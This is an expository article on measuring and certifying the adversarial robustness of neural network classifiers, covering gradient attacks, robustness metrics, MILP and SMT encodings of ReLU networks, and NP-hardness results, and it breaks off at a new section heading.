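# Certifying and estimating the adversarial robustness of neural networks with constraint encodings

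## Adversarial examples and how robustness is measured

A neural network classifier takes an input, such as a photograph or a scanned digit, and returns one label from a fixed list. Its adversarial robustness is the degree to which that label stays the same when the input changes slightly. Many networks that label nearly every test image correctly have very little robustness, and someone who knows the network can cause a wrong label by changing an image too slightly for people to see. Researchers assess robustness by searching for such changes, or by trying to prove that none exists within a given distance of the input. They write the network's computation as a system of constraints (equations, inequalities and either-or choices) and run a solver on it for the proofs and some of the searches.

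The input is a vector x of n numbers. For MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits used for most of the early measurements, n is 784, one number per pixel. The network computes a score for each label, and its answer is the label with the highest score. The margin is the score of the correct label minus the score of a rival, so the answer is correct when the margin over every rival is positive. If the correct label "3" scores 4.1 and its closest rival "8" scores 3.2, the smallest margin is 0.9. The network computes the scores through layers of weighted sums, each followed by an activation function, usually the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which returns max(0, z). Each ReLU is linear on either side of zero, so the whole network is piecewise linear, meaning that the input space splits into regions within which the scores are linear functions of x.

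### Small changes that alter the label

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, first described adversarial examples in deep networks. They looked for the smallest perturbation, measured by Euclidean length, that would make a network assign a chosen wrong label, but could find it only approximately. Some of the resulting images were indistinguishable from the originals by eye. Many of the images also fooled other networks, including ones with a different architecture or different training images.

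An adversarial example is an input close to a correctly classified one that the network labels differently. "Close" needs a distance, and work on proofs mostly uses the ℓ∞ norm, the largest change to any single coordinate. The perturbation ball of radius ε around x is then

B(x, ε) = { x′ : |x′ⱼ − xⱼ| ≤ ε for every coordinate j },

which is really a box, usually trimmed so that pixel values stay within their valid range. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave a reason for this choice. An image stored with 8 bits per pixel has already lost every difference smaller than 1/255 of the brightness range, so a classifier has no good reason to react to one.

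They also explained why such small differences can matter so much. If every input to a weighted sum of n inputs shifts by ε in whichever direction raises the sum, the sum grows by ε·m·n, where m is the average absolute weight. With 784 inputs, m = 0.05 and ε = 0.1, the sum grows by 3.92. Random shifts of the same size mostly cancel, and if all the weights have the same magnitude, they typically move the sum by only about 0.14. This is why a network can tolerate visible noise but fail on a deliberately chosen change that is too small to see.

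Gradient attacks use the gradient of the training loss with respect to the input, which gives, for each pixel, the direction in which a small change increases the loss. Goodfellow and colleagues' fast gradient sign method takes one full step in that direction, x′ = x + ε·sign(∇ₓ loss). On MNIST, with pixel values from 0 to 1 and ε = 0.25, it raised one network's error rate to 89.4%. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps, moving the point back into the ball whenever a step leaves it, and can restart from many random points. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made PGD the standard attack.

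When such an attack fails, an adversarial example may still exist. The gradient describes the loss only near the current point, so the attack can stop at a local maximum. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD 100,000 times on each of several images and found that the final losses were tightly clustered, which is decent evidence that gradient methods rarely find much higher losses. They acknowledged that isolated points with much higher loss could still exist.

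Exact solvers have since found adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss. *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (Carlini, Katz and colleagues, 2017) computed the true nearest adversarial examples for a network with fewer than 100 hidden neurons. A strong gradient attack came within about 12% of the optimal distance on average, but in many cases the true nearest example was 30% or 40% closer because the gradient initially pointed away from it. Taking random steps before the attack did not help much. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) measured how many vulnerable images an attack missed across a whole test set. For an MNIST network trained to resist changes of ε = 0.1, PGD exposed failures on 4.11% of images, while the true figure was 4.38%. For a network of the same design at ε = 0.4, the figures were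 39.22% and 48.98%, so PGD failed to expose the vulnerability in nearly 10% of all test images.

### Measuring distance instead of counting successful attacks

The adversarial examples an attack misses matter more once people train against that attack. *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints* (Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues, 2016) described the usual procedure of the time. A researcher runs an algorithm to find a network's adversarial examples, adds them to the training data, trains a new network, and runs the same algorithm again. If it finds fewer examples, the researcher declares the new network more robust. But the new network may have overfitted to that algorithm, and a different algorithm may find as many adversarial examples as before. The paper reported this in a digit classifier. Defences in general have a poor record. Carlini and colleagues noted that new attacks had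 defeated seven of the defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference, which was over half of the total.

Bastani and colleagues proposed to measure something that does not depend on any attack. Write f(x) for the label that the network gives to x. The pointwise robustness of f at x is the distance to the nearest input with another label:

ρ(f, x) = inf { ε ≥ 0 : some x′ in B(x, ε) has f(x′) ≠ f(x) }.

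From it they built two statistics over the distribution of inputs. The adversarial frequency is the probability that an input fails within ε, and the adversarial severity is the average distance among the inputs that do fail:

φ(f, ε) = Pr[ ρ(f, x) ≤ ε ]

μ(f, ε) = E[ ρ(f, x) | ρ(f, x) ≤ ε ].

On a finite test set, the estimate of φ is the fraction of inputs with ρ ≤ ε, and the estimate of μ is the mean of ρ over those inputs. If there are no such inputs, μ is undefined. A smaller μ is worse because the failures then require smaller perturbations on average.

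Frequency and severity can disagree about which of two networks is better. Here are two invented networks, each measured on five inputs, with distances in brightness levels out of 255 and ε = 20 (the threshold that Bastani and colleagues used):

| Network | Distances ρ | Frequency at ε = 20 | Severity at ε = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 5, 28, 31, 40 | 2/5 = 40% | (3 + 5)/2 = 4 |
| B | 15, 17, 18, 18, 35 | 4/5 = 80% | (15 + 17 + 18 + 18)/4 = 17 |

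A fails half as often as B, but where A fails, a change of three to five levels is enough to cause the failure. Bastani and colleagues generally consider frequency more important than severity, and use severity to distinguish between networks with similar frequencies.

That seems the right priority, because severity can worsen even when no input becomes easier to attack. Suppose further training moves B's two inputs at distance 18 out to 25 and leaves the others unchanged. The frequency drops to 40%, but the average no longer includes the two inputs that improved, so the severity falls from 17 to 16, which counts as worse. Something similar happened when Bastani and colleagues retrained a digit classifier on adversarial examples from the method of Szegedy and colleagues and measured it with that same method. Frequency improved from 1.32% to 0.99%, while severity worsened from 11.9 to 10.9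 levels.

Later papers have not always kept the condition ρ ≤ ε. *Metrics and Methods for Robustness Evaluation of Neural Networks with Generative Models* (Buzhinsky, Nerinovsky and Tripakis, 2020) restates severity as the mean distance over all inputs. This mean cannot decrease unless some input's distance decreases, but it is a different statistic from the original. It is 21.4 for A and 20.6 for B, so A now scores better on "severity" too. Anyone comparing severities across papers has to check which average each paper uses.

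### Accuracy under attack and certified accuracy

Most current papers report accuracy under attack and certified accuracy instead of frequency and severity. Accuracy under attack is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and for which a named attack finds no adversarial example. Certified accuracy is the share that the network classifies correctly and that some method proves robust at ε. The true robust accuracy lies between the two, as *Cascading Robustness Verification* (Maleki, Adibi and colleagues, 2026) sets out. Accuracy under attack can be too high because an attack can miss adversarial examples, and certified accuracy can be too low because a proof method can fail on robust inputs.

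Certified accuracy depends on the proof method as well as the network. Tjeng and colleagues tested an MNIST network at ε = 0.1 that labels 98.11% of unperturbed test images correctly. Its accuracy under PGD is 95.89% and its true robust accuracy is 95.62%, but the best certified accuracy before their work was 94.18%. The 1.44-point gap between true robust accuracy and certified accuracy comes entirely from the proof method. The gap can be much wider. In one of Maleki and colleagues' experiments, also on MNIST, running a proof method that needs little computation before one that needs much more raised certified accuracy from 22% to 36%, against an upper bound of 48%, with the network and ε unchanged.

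The adversarial frequency is the share of images whose predicted label can be changed by a small perturbation, whether or not that label was correct. Robust accuracy also requires the original label to be correct, so the adversarial frequency can be lower than one minus the robust accuracy. In Tjeng and colleagues' network, 4.38% of images fail the robust accuracy test. This includes 1.89% that are misclassified without any perturbation and 2.49% that are classified correctly but have an adversarial example nearby. The adversarial frequency is therefore between 2.49% and 4.38%, depending on how many of the misclassified images also have a nearby input with a different predicted label.

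### Three hard cases for the definitions

The value of ρ for an input that the network already misclassifies depends on the definition of robustness. *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) sorts the definitions in use by what they compare the prediction on the perturbed input with. Bastani and colleagues compare it with the prediction on the original input, so a misclassified input can count as perfectly robust. Under this definition, a network that answers "7" to everything has an adversarial frequency of zero at every ε, even though it is right only a tenth of the time on ten equally common digits. Tjeng and colleagues compare it with the true label of the original input, which makes a misclassified input a failure at distance zero. This is sensible for measuring accuracy but bad for measuring severity, because in their network at ε = 0.1, ordinary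 errors would make up 43% of the failures and lower the average distance by the same proportion. The two comparisons agree on correctly classified inputs, which is a good reason to compute ρ only on those and report ordinary errors separately.

The treatment of ties matters less, but it can change ρ. In Bastani and colleagues' constraints, an input has a label if that label's score is at least as high as every other, so at a tie both labels qualify. Tjeng and colleagues count a failure only if a rival scores strictly higher. Usually ρ is the same either way, because it is an infimum and the margin passes through zero, so the rival scores higher immediately beyond the tie. ReLUs can produce exceptions. Suppose the correct label scores max(0, 1 − x), its only rival scores 0, and the starting input is x = 0. The scores are equal from x = 1 onwards, so ρ is 1 if a tie counts as a failure and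 infinite otherwise. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, require the smallest margin over the whole ball to be greater than zero, which treats a tie as a failure and is the cautious choice.

Every definition so far assumes that the true label is constant over the ball, which can fail when the threshold is large enough to change what a person sees. If a perturbation turns a 3 into something people would read as an 8, and the network classifies it as an 8, it counts as an adversarial example under these definitions even though the classification is correct. Diochnos and colleagues therefore prefer to compare the new prediction with the true label of the perturbed input. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) points out that this label is usually unavailable, so the comparison can rarely be made.

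In practice researchers choose an ε small enough for the assumption to look safe. Goodfellow and colleagues justified 0.25 on MNIST by noting that its pixels are nearly all either ink or blank, and that people read the perturbed digits without difficulty. The assumption certainly fails by 0.5. At that radius the ball around every image contains the uniformly grey image in which each pixel equals 0.5. The network must give the grey image some single label, so it cannot be robust on both a 3 and an 8 that it classifies correctly. A poor score at such a radius is no fault of the network. (Whether a norm ball of any radius captures what people mean by "similar" is a separate dispute.)

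### Bounding ρ from above and below

Computing ρ exactly is hard, but bounding it is straightforward in principle. An adversarial example at distance d shows that ρ ≤ d, and a proof that no input within ε has a different label shows that ρ ≥ ε. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, compared upper bounds from PGD with lower bounds from a broad family of fast proof methods on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs. They found that the upper bound was consistently 1.5 to 5 times the lower one. Tjeng and colleagues, who had the exact values for some small networks, found that the best proved distance was less than half the true one.

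An exact method closes the gap by bisection. Carlini and colleagues started with an interval from zero to the distance of an adversarial example found by a gradient attack. They then used a solver to check whether the network had an adversarial example within a chosen distance inside that interval. If there was none, that distance became the lower end of the interval. Otherwise, the solver produced an example that lowered the upper end. They stopped when the interval was shorter than 0.001. On their ordinary network, the average attack distance among the searches that finished was 0.042, and narrowing an interval of that length enough to stop takes six queries. The exact average for those searches was 0.038. Only 38 of the 90 searches finished in the time allowed, even though the network was small.

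An attack overestimates the distance ρ, so it underestimates how often a network fails. A proof method does the opposite. The error in severity can go either way. Network A in the table truly fails at distances 3 and 5, so its severity is 4. An attack that reports 3 and 22 misses the second failure and gives a severity of 3, while an attack that reports 6 and 8 counts both failures and gives 7. A severity based on attacks alone is therefore neither an upper nor a lower bound, and it deserves less trust than the frequency printed beside it.

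A verifier is a program that takes a network, an input and an ε and tries to decide whether the input is robust. It is sound if it never declares a non-robust input robust, and complete if it always reaches a verdict given enough time. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always answers "unknown" is sound. The useful incomplete verifiers analyze a set that contains every output the network can produce on the ball, along with some it cannot. If no output in this set has a wrong label, the input is robust. If one does, the verifier cannot determine whether the network can produce that output, so the input goes uncertified. Maleki and colleagues call a robust input that goes uncertified in this way a false negative, and they note that the reverse error, a certificate for a non-robust input, cannot occur.

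Deciding exactly whether a ReLU network is robust at an input is NP-hard, so every known method takes exponential time in the worst case. Under a time limit, even a complete verifier leaves some inputs undecided, though more time can settle them.

The verifiers use three kinds of solver. A linear program (LP) solver finds the smallest value of a linear function subject to linear equations and inequalities, or reports that no values satisfy them all. LP solvers are efficient even for large problems. A mixed-integer linear program (MILP) solver does the same when some variables must be whole numbers. Tjeng and colleagues use 0-or-1 variables to record whether a ReLU is off or on. A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver decides whether a logical formula built from arithmetic statements is true for at least one choice of values. Reluplex, which Carlini and colleagues used to compute their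 exact distances, is an SMT solver adapted to ReLUs.

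## Writing a network and its robustness as constraints

A perturbation ball contains infinitely many inputs, so no program can check them one at a time. A solver treats the input as an unknown and looks for a value that satisfies a list of conditions. Bastani and colleagues build this list from linear equations and inequalities joined by "and" and "or". The list is satisfiable if some choice of values for the unknowns makes every condition true, and its feasible set is the set of all such choices.

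### From layers to constraints

Each neuron gets two variables, z for the value that enters its ReLU and h for the value that leaves it. A linear layer becomes one equation per neuron,

zⱼ = Wⱼ·h + bⱼ,

where Wⱼ is the neuron's row of weights, bⱼ is its bias, and h is the vector of outputs from the layer before (for the first layer, the input x). Convolutional layers produce equations of the same kind. Each ReLU becomes an either-or choice:

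(z < 0 and h = 0) or (z ≥ 0 and h = z).

Max-pooling, which outputs the largest of several values, needs a similar choice of which value is the largest. For the output label ℓ, the list ends with one inequality for each other label, requiring ℓ to score at least as high as that label.

Write C(x, ℓ) for the whole list. Bastani and colleagues' theorem is that f(x) = ℓ if and only if C(x, ℓ) is satisfiable. They give no proof, but the argument is short. Fix x. The first layer's equations then leave exactly one possible value for each z. Since z is either negative or not, exactly one side of each either-or choice can hold, and that side leaves exactly one possible h. The same reasoning applies to the next layer and so on up to the scores, so only one assignment satisfies all of these constraints, and it is the network's own computation on x. The final inequalities then hold exactly when ℓ has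 the top score. (A tied input has to count as having both labels.)

To search for adversarial examples around an input x*, the solver treats x as unknown too and adds the perturbation ball, which takes two linear inequalities per coordinate. The distance from x* to the nearest input with label ℓ is

ρ(f, x*, ℓ) = inf { ε ≥ 0 : C(x, ℓ) and ‖x − x*‖∞ ≤ ε are satisfiable together },

and the pointwise robustness is the smallest of these distances over all labels other than the original one. For handwritten digits that means nine separate problems. Bosman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Solver-Level Warmstarting for Neural Network Verification*, put all the rivals into one problem instead. They maximise the highest rival score minus the correct score, and the input is robust if the maximum is below zero. The price is one more either-or choice, over which rival scores highest.

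Without the either-or choices, the encoding would be a linear program. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) notes that the usual verification questions are linear programs for a network with no activation functions. The feasible set of a linear program is convex, meaning it contains the line segment between any two of its points. The ReLU constraint allows (z, h) = (−1, 0) and (1, 1) but not their midpoint (0, 0.5), so no set of linear inequalities on z and h can express it exactly.

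### A network with two ReLUs

A network small enough to solve by hand has one input x, two hidden neurons and one rival label:

h1 = ReLU(x + 0.5)

h2 = ReLU(x − 1)

m = 2·h1 − 10·h2 + 1

Here m is the margin. At x = 0, h1 is 0.5 and h2 is 0, so the margin is 2 and the classification is correct. The constraints for an adversarial example within ε of 0, counting a tie as a failure, are

−ε ≤ x ≤ ε

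z1 = x + 0.5 and z2 = x − 1

(z1 < 0 and h1 = 0) or (z1 ≥ 0 and h1 = z1)

(z2 < 0 and h2 = 0) or (z2 ≥ 0 and h2 = z2)

m = 2·h1 − 10·h2 + 1 and m ≤ 0.

Two either-or choices make four cases, and in each case the margin is a linear function of x:

| h1 | h2 | Inputs | Margin | Where m ≤ 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | x < −0.5 | 1 | nowhere |
| on | off | −0.5 ≤ x < 1 | 2x + 2 | nowhere |
| on | on | x ≥ 1 | 12 − 8x | x ≥ 1.5 |
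| off | on | none | | |

The nearest point with m = 0 is x = 1.5, so ρ = 1.5. As x increases from 0, the margin rises from 2 to 4 before it falls. A gradient attack that starts at x = 0 therefore moves left, where the margin levels off at 1 and the gradient vanishes.

### Mixed-integer linear programs

In the MILP form, a 0-1 variable a (1 for on, 0 for off) replaces each either-or choice. The usual encoding, which Tjeng and colleagues use, also needs a lower bound L and an upper bound U on the neuron's input z over the perturbation ball:

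h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ U·a, h ≤ z − L·(1 − a).

If a = 1, the last inequality becomes h ≤ z, which together with h ≥ z gives h = z. If a = 0, the third inequality becomes h ≤ 0, so h = 0. In each case, the other upper bound on h has no effect.

At ε = 1.4 the input to h1 lies in [−0.9, 1.9] and the input to h2 lies in [−2.4, 0.4]. The whole problem is to minimise 2·h1 − 10·h2 + 1 subject to

−1.4 ≤ x ≤ 1.4, z1 = x + 0.5, z2 = x − 1

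h1 ≥ 0, h1 ≥ z1, h1 ≤ 1.9·a1, h1 ≤ z1 + 0.9·(1 − a1)

h2 ≥ 0, h2 ≥ z2, h2 ≤ 0.4·a2, h2 ≤ z2 + 2.4·(1 − a2)

a1 and a2 each equal to 0 or 1.

The minimum is 0.8, at x = 1.4, so the network is robust at this radius.

Only unstable neurons need a 0-1 variable. If L ≥ 0, the ReLU is always on and the encoding is h = z, and if U ≤ 0, it is h = 0. In the example, both neurons are stable up to ε = 0.5, so the problem is a linear program. Between 0.5 and 1 only h1 is unstable, and beyond 1 both are. For a single hidden layer, exact bounds are easy to find because each input coordinate can be set independently to the end of its range that minimizes or maximizes z. In deeper networks, the inputs to a neuron depend on one another, so exact bounds are hard to compute and verifiers usually use looser ones.

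Loose bounds keep the encoding exact but make it slower to solve. A MILP solver begins by letting each a take any value between 0 and 1, which turns the problem into a linear program with a lower minimum. Bosman and colleagues note that tighter constants can strengthen this linear program and reduce the search that follows. At x = 0, for example, the true value of h2 is 0. With the constants above, a2 = 0.5 allows h2 to reach 0.2, which lowers the margin from 2 to 0. With 100 in place of both constants, h2 can reach 49.5 and the margin −493, a bound that is almost useless to the solver. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) tested a general-purpose MILP solver with a single very large constant for every neuron, so it probably understated what such solvers can do.

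Constants that are too small are worse, because they make the answer wrong. For example, reusing the constants for ε = 1.4 at ε = 1.6 forces z2 ≤ 0.4, which excludes every x above 1.4, including the adversarial examples from 1.5 to 1.6. The solver would then wrongly report that the network is robust.

The MILP form is well suited to finding the smallest margin, since the solver returns both its value and the input that attains it. It also works well on small networks. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the winner, α,β-CROWN, uses a MILP formulation for smaller networks, with tight bounds on the neurons from a faster method.

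### Logical, quadratic and Boolean forms

SMT solvers accept the either-or choice almost as it stands. In SMT-LIB, their common input language, Katz and colleagues write a ReLU as "h equals z if z ≥ 0, else 0". For the example at ε = 1.4, the formula is

−1.4 ≤ x ≤ 1.4

h1 = (if x + 0.5 ≥ 0 then x + 0.5 else 0)

h2 = (if x − 1 ≥ 0 then x − 1 else 0)

2·h1 − 10·h2 + 1 ≤ 0.

No x satisfies the constraints, which proves robustness. If the limits are ±1.5, x = 1.5 satisfies them, with h1 = 2 and h2 = 0.5.

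A general-purpose SMT solver may have to try all 2ⁿ on/off combinations of n ReLUs, and Katz and colleagues found that this happens in practice as well as in theory. They therefore made "h = ReLU(z)" a basic constraint alongside the linear ones, so that their solver can delay deciding whether a ReLU is on or off, and often avoid deciding at all.

The logical form suits properties with many "and"s and "or"s, and it has become the standard way to state a verification problem, whichever solver is used. The competition's format, VNN-LIB, began as a subset of SMT-LIB. Each file describes the counterexamples to a property, so showing that the description is unsatisfiable proves the property. For robustness, a counterexample is an input in the ball that the network assigns to another class. Ladner and colleagues report that version 2.0, released in 2026, adds a formal grammar, nonlinear operations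 and properties that involve several networks.

The quadratic form has neither cases nor 0-1 variables:

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h·(h − z) = 0.

The product is zero only if h = 0 or h = z, and the two inequalities ensure that h is the larger of the two. The ball −1.4 ≤ x ≤ 1.4 can also be written as a quadratic constraint, x² ≤ 1.96. The problem is still non-convex and no easier to solve exactly, but the quadratic form is useful for semidefinite relaxations, which replace each product of two variables with a new variable.

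A binarised network, in which every weight and every activation is +1 or −1, needs no arithmetic on real numbers after its input layer. Suppose a neuron has three inputs with weights +1, −1 and +1, and outputs +1 when their weighted sum is positive. It does so exactly when at least two of the statements "p is +1", "q is −1" and "r is +1" are true, which is the Boolean formula

(p and not q) or (p and r) or (not q and r).

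For a neuron with hundreds of inputs, listing every combination like this would take far too long. Extra Boolean variables that keep a running count of the true statements keep the formula manageable. Narodytska and colleagues verified binarised networks by translating them into Boolean formulas. These suit SAT solvers, which are programs that decide whether a Boolean formula can be true. The two-ReLU example has no exact translation of this kind because its values are real numbers.

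Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verification of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers*, handle activations with more than two steps or pieces. They write the problem for Ising machines, special-purpose hardware that searches for the 0-1 values that minimise a quadratic function and has room for only a limited number of variables. To save variables, they number each neuron's κ pieces in binary, which takes about log₂ κ variables instead of κ, so eight pieces need three variables instead of eight. For smooth activations such as the sigmoid, they enclose the curve between two staircases and make the steps finer until the result is conclusive. On an MNIST network with ReLUs, binary numbering halved the number of 0-1 variables, but only compared with an encoding that uses two per ReLU. The MILP above already uses one, so the idea matters mostly for activations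 with many pieces.

### NP-completeness

Deciding robustness exactly is NP-hard. The underlying question, whether some input satisfies given linear constraints while the network's output satisfies others, is NP-complete. This means that a short certificate can confirm a "yes" in polynomial time and that every other problem with this property can be translated into it. Here "yes" means an adversarial example exists and "no" means the network is robust, but a "no" may have no short certificate.

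A list of which ReLUs are on and which are off can certify a "yes" answer, because fixing these states leaves a linear program, which a solver can check in polynomial time. *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) uses this argument to repair the one in Katz and colleagues' paper, which uses the adversarial input itself as the certificate without showing that its coordinates have a reasonably short description. The repaired argument also shows that the problem takes polynomial time if the number of ReLUs is bounded by a constant, since a solver can try every combination of states.

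For the other half of the proof, Katz and colleagues translate 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem, into a network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "X1 or X2 or not X3", and the question is whether some assignment of true and false makes every clause true. The network has one input per variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false. "Not x" becomes 1 − x. A clause whose three terms have the values q1, q2 and q3 becomes

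y = 1 − ReLU(1 − q1 − q2 − q3),

which is 1 if at least one term is 1 and 0 if all three are 0. The ReLU keeps y at exactly 1 when several terms are true. The last neuron adds up the clauses, so with k clauses the output reaches k exactly when they are all true. In the clause "X1 or X2 or not X3", the inputs (0, 0, 1) give 1 − ReLU(1 − 0 − 0 − 0) = 0, and changing X1 to 1 gives 1 − ReLU(0) = 1.

The network's inputs can also be fractions, however, and fractions break the translation. If every input is 1/2, the three terms of each clause add up to 1.5 and each clause outputs 1, so every formula looks satisfiable. Katz and colleagues tried to exclude fractions by adding, for each input, the sum ReLU(δ − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + δ), with δ very small, and requiring it to lie between 0 and δ. Sälzer and Lange showed that this excludes nothing. At x = 1/2, for instance, the sum is 0, which the constraint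 allows. Their replacement is

ReLU(1/2 − x) + ReLU(x − 1/2) = |x − 1/2|,

which, for x between 0 and 1, equals 1/2 only at the two ends.

They also fitted the whole construction into a single hidden layer with one output. With a constant added and the sign reversed, that output is a margin. For n variables and k clauses it is

m(x) = n/2 − Σ |xᵢ − 1/2| + Σ ReLU(1 − q1 − q2 − q3),

where the first sum runs over the variables and the second over the clauses. Take the ball of radius 1/2 around the point where every xᵢ is 1/2. At its centre the margin is n/2. Nowhere in the ball is it negative, and it is zero exactly where every input is 0 or 1 and every clause is true. If a tie counts as a failure, an adversarial example exists exactly when the formula is satisfiable. A verifier that decided robustness in polynomial time for every network would therefore solve 3-SAT in polynomial time too,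 and with it every problem in NP.

### Other hardness results and what they mean in practice

Restricting the network rarely makes the problem easier in the worst case. Sälzer and Lange showed that it remains NP-hard even when all weights and biases come from three values: zero, one positive number and one negative number.

Having few inputs makes the problem easier. With one input and one hidden layer, n ReLUs divide the line into at most n + 1 regions, far fewer than the 2ⁿ combinations of states when n is large. (The example has three regions and four combinations.) With d inputs and ℓ layers, going through all the regions takes on the order of n^((ℓ−1)d) steps, which is polynomial if d and ℓ are fixed but grows very quickly with d. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo et al., 2025) proves that this method is essentially optimal,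 assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely believed conjecture that 3-SAT takes exponential time.

Soltanalian (2026) proved in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* that exact verification can remain hard even after a little random noise is added to a network's weights, so the hardness does not depend on weights that line up exactly. The simplex method, by contrast, is slow on specially built linear programs but fast on average once they have been slightly perturbed. The proof starts from 3-SAT formulas in which either all k clauses can be true together or every assignment violates at least a tenth of them. Telling these two cases apart is NP-hard. Soltanalian turns such a formula into a network with one hidden layer whose largest output is a third of the number of clauses that can be true together, so the largest outputs in the two cases differ by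 at least k/30. The total effect of noise on all the weights also grows in proportion to k, but at a standard deviation of 2⁻¹¹ (about 0.0005, for weights between −1 and 1) the chance that it changes the verdict is at most e^(−k/8). No sound and complete verifier can therefore have polynomial expected running time on every such noisy network, unless randomised algorithms can solve all NP problems efficiently.

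The problem becomes harder still if the weights are uncertain as well as the input. If the weight −10 in the example could be any w between −11 and −9, the margin would contain the product w·h2 of two unknowns, and the constraints would no longer be linear even with every ReLU's state fixed. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* shows that verification with uncertain weights is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. This result holds even for networks without activation functions, and however narrow the ranges of the weights. Researchers generally believe that deciding whether such a system has a real solution is harder than any problem in NP.

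Worst-case hardness means that, unless P = NP, a verifier that always finishes in polynomial time must leave some robust inputs uncertified or some non-robust inputs undetected. The proofs concern networks built to encode difficult formulas, so they don't establish how long verification takes for a particular trained network at a particular ε. Soltanalian states explicitly that the noise result does not predict running times on trained networks, and leaves open the possibility of fast algorithms when there are few inputs, few unstable neurons or large margins from training.

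The number of neurons is a poor guide to difficulty. Katz and colleagues proved properties of prototype collision-avoidance networks for unmanned aircraft, each with 300 ReLUs and so about 10⁹⁰ combinations of states. Earlier specialised tools had handled networks with only 10 to 20 hidden neurons. On Carlini and colleagues' digit classifier, which has fewer neurons than the aircraft networks, the same solver finished fewer than half of the searches. One likely reason is that the aircraft networks have five inputs and the digit classifier has 784. The number of unstable neurons is a better guide, since k of them leave at most 2ᵏ linear programs to solve. That number depends on ε, how tight the bounds are and how the network was trained, all of which someone running a verifier can influence.

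### Leaving out some of the 0-1 variables

Until recently, exact encodings had one 0-1 variable or one case split for every unstable neuron. Xu, Zhang and Du (2026), in *SART*, found that some neurons in the last hidden layer do not need one. They start from the identity

ReLU(z) = (z + |z|)/2,

which turns the example's margin into

m = z1 + |z1| − 5·z2 − 5·|z2| + 1.

The absolute value |z1| has a positive coefficient and |z2| a negative one. When the goal is to minimise m, only |z2| needs a 0-1 variable.

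If we keep only the constraints h1 ≥ 0 and h1 ≥ z1 and drop the two that contain a1, h1 can take values that are too large. But its coefficient in m is +2, so any such value makes m larger than necessary. At the minimum, h1 therefore equals the larger of 0 and z1, which is exactly the ReLU. The coefficient of h2 is −10, so a larger h2 makes m smaller. Without an upper limit, h2 would grow without bound, and the correct limit depends on whether the ReLU is on. At ε = 1.4, the problem therefore needs a2 but not a1. The minimum is 1 with a2 = 0 and 0.8 with a2 = 1, and the solver needs at most two linear programs instead of four.

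Xu and colleagues prove the general case by writing z = v − u, where u and v are non-negative and u·v = 0, so v is the ReLU's output and |z| = u + v. The condition u·v = 0 can be dropped when |z| has a positive coefficient in a minimisation, because whenever u and v are both positive, subtracting the same amount from each leaves z unchanged and lowers the objective. The same proof works for other activations made from z and |z|, such as the leaky ReLU, which has a small positive slope below zero.

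For a maximisation, the roles of the signs are reversed, so in the example h2 would need no 0-1 variable but h1 would. The 50% saving that the paper reports for the last hidden layer is for minimising and maximising the same quantity combined. A verifier solves both problems when it computes lower and upper bounds for a neuron, but to prove robustness it only has to minimise the margin. The saving in that single problem equals the share of unstable neurons with positive coefficients, which can range from 0% to 100%.

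The same distinction affects the paper's advice on designing networks that are easy to verify. Xu and colleagues put the worst-case work of computing both bounds at about 2^p + 2^q, where p and q are the numbers of unstable neurons with positive and negative weights. For 20 neurons this is 2,048 if the signs are evenly split and about a million if they are all the same, so they recommend balancing the signs. For the margin alone, however, the best case is for all 20 coefficients to be positive, because the last layer then needs no 0-1 variables. Xu and colleagues say they have no experimental evidence that balanced networks are easier to verify.

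The saving disappears in earlier layers, where a neuron affects the margin through later ReLUs. Raising its output may raise the margin at some inputs and lower it at others, so dropping its upper limits is no longer safe. Xu and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, every exact encoding needs these variables. This result must be about networks in general, because a neuron followed only by positive weights is an exception. Such neurons are rare in trained networks, but raising their output can never lower the margin, so the argument for h1 applies to them too.

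Their verifier, LayerABS, gets some benefit in the earlier layers by working through the network one layer at a time. When it bounds the neurons in a layer, it ignores everything after them, so the previous layer temporarily becomes the last hidden layer. Each step computes both a minimum and a maximum, so the full 50% applies. The tighter bounds also show that some later neurons are stable and therefore need no 0-1 variable in any encoding.

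To measure the effect of the encoding alone, Xu and colleagues compared the new encoding with the standard MILP on ten small networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10, with 100 images each and a limit of 2,000 seconds per image. On images that both encodings settled in time, the new one reduced the average time by 10.0% to 34.4%. With timeouts included, the reduction was 1.8% to 23.5%, and the new encoding settled one to six more images per network. On seven difficult images with a limit of 20,000 seconds, it reduced the time by 21% to 61%. In LayerABS, which already has good bounds, replacing the standard encoding with the new one reduced the time by 2.8% to 8.6% with timeouts included.

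These gains are useful, but they do not change which networks can be verified in practice. On the largest network in the comparison, with nine layers of 200 neurons, the standard encoding timed out on 79 of the 100 images and the new one on 78.

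## Estimating robustness with a linear program on one linear region

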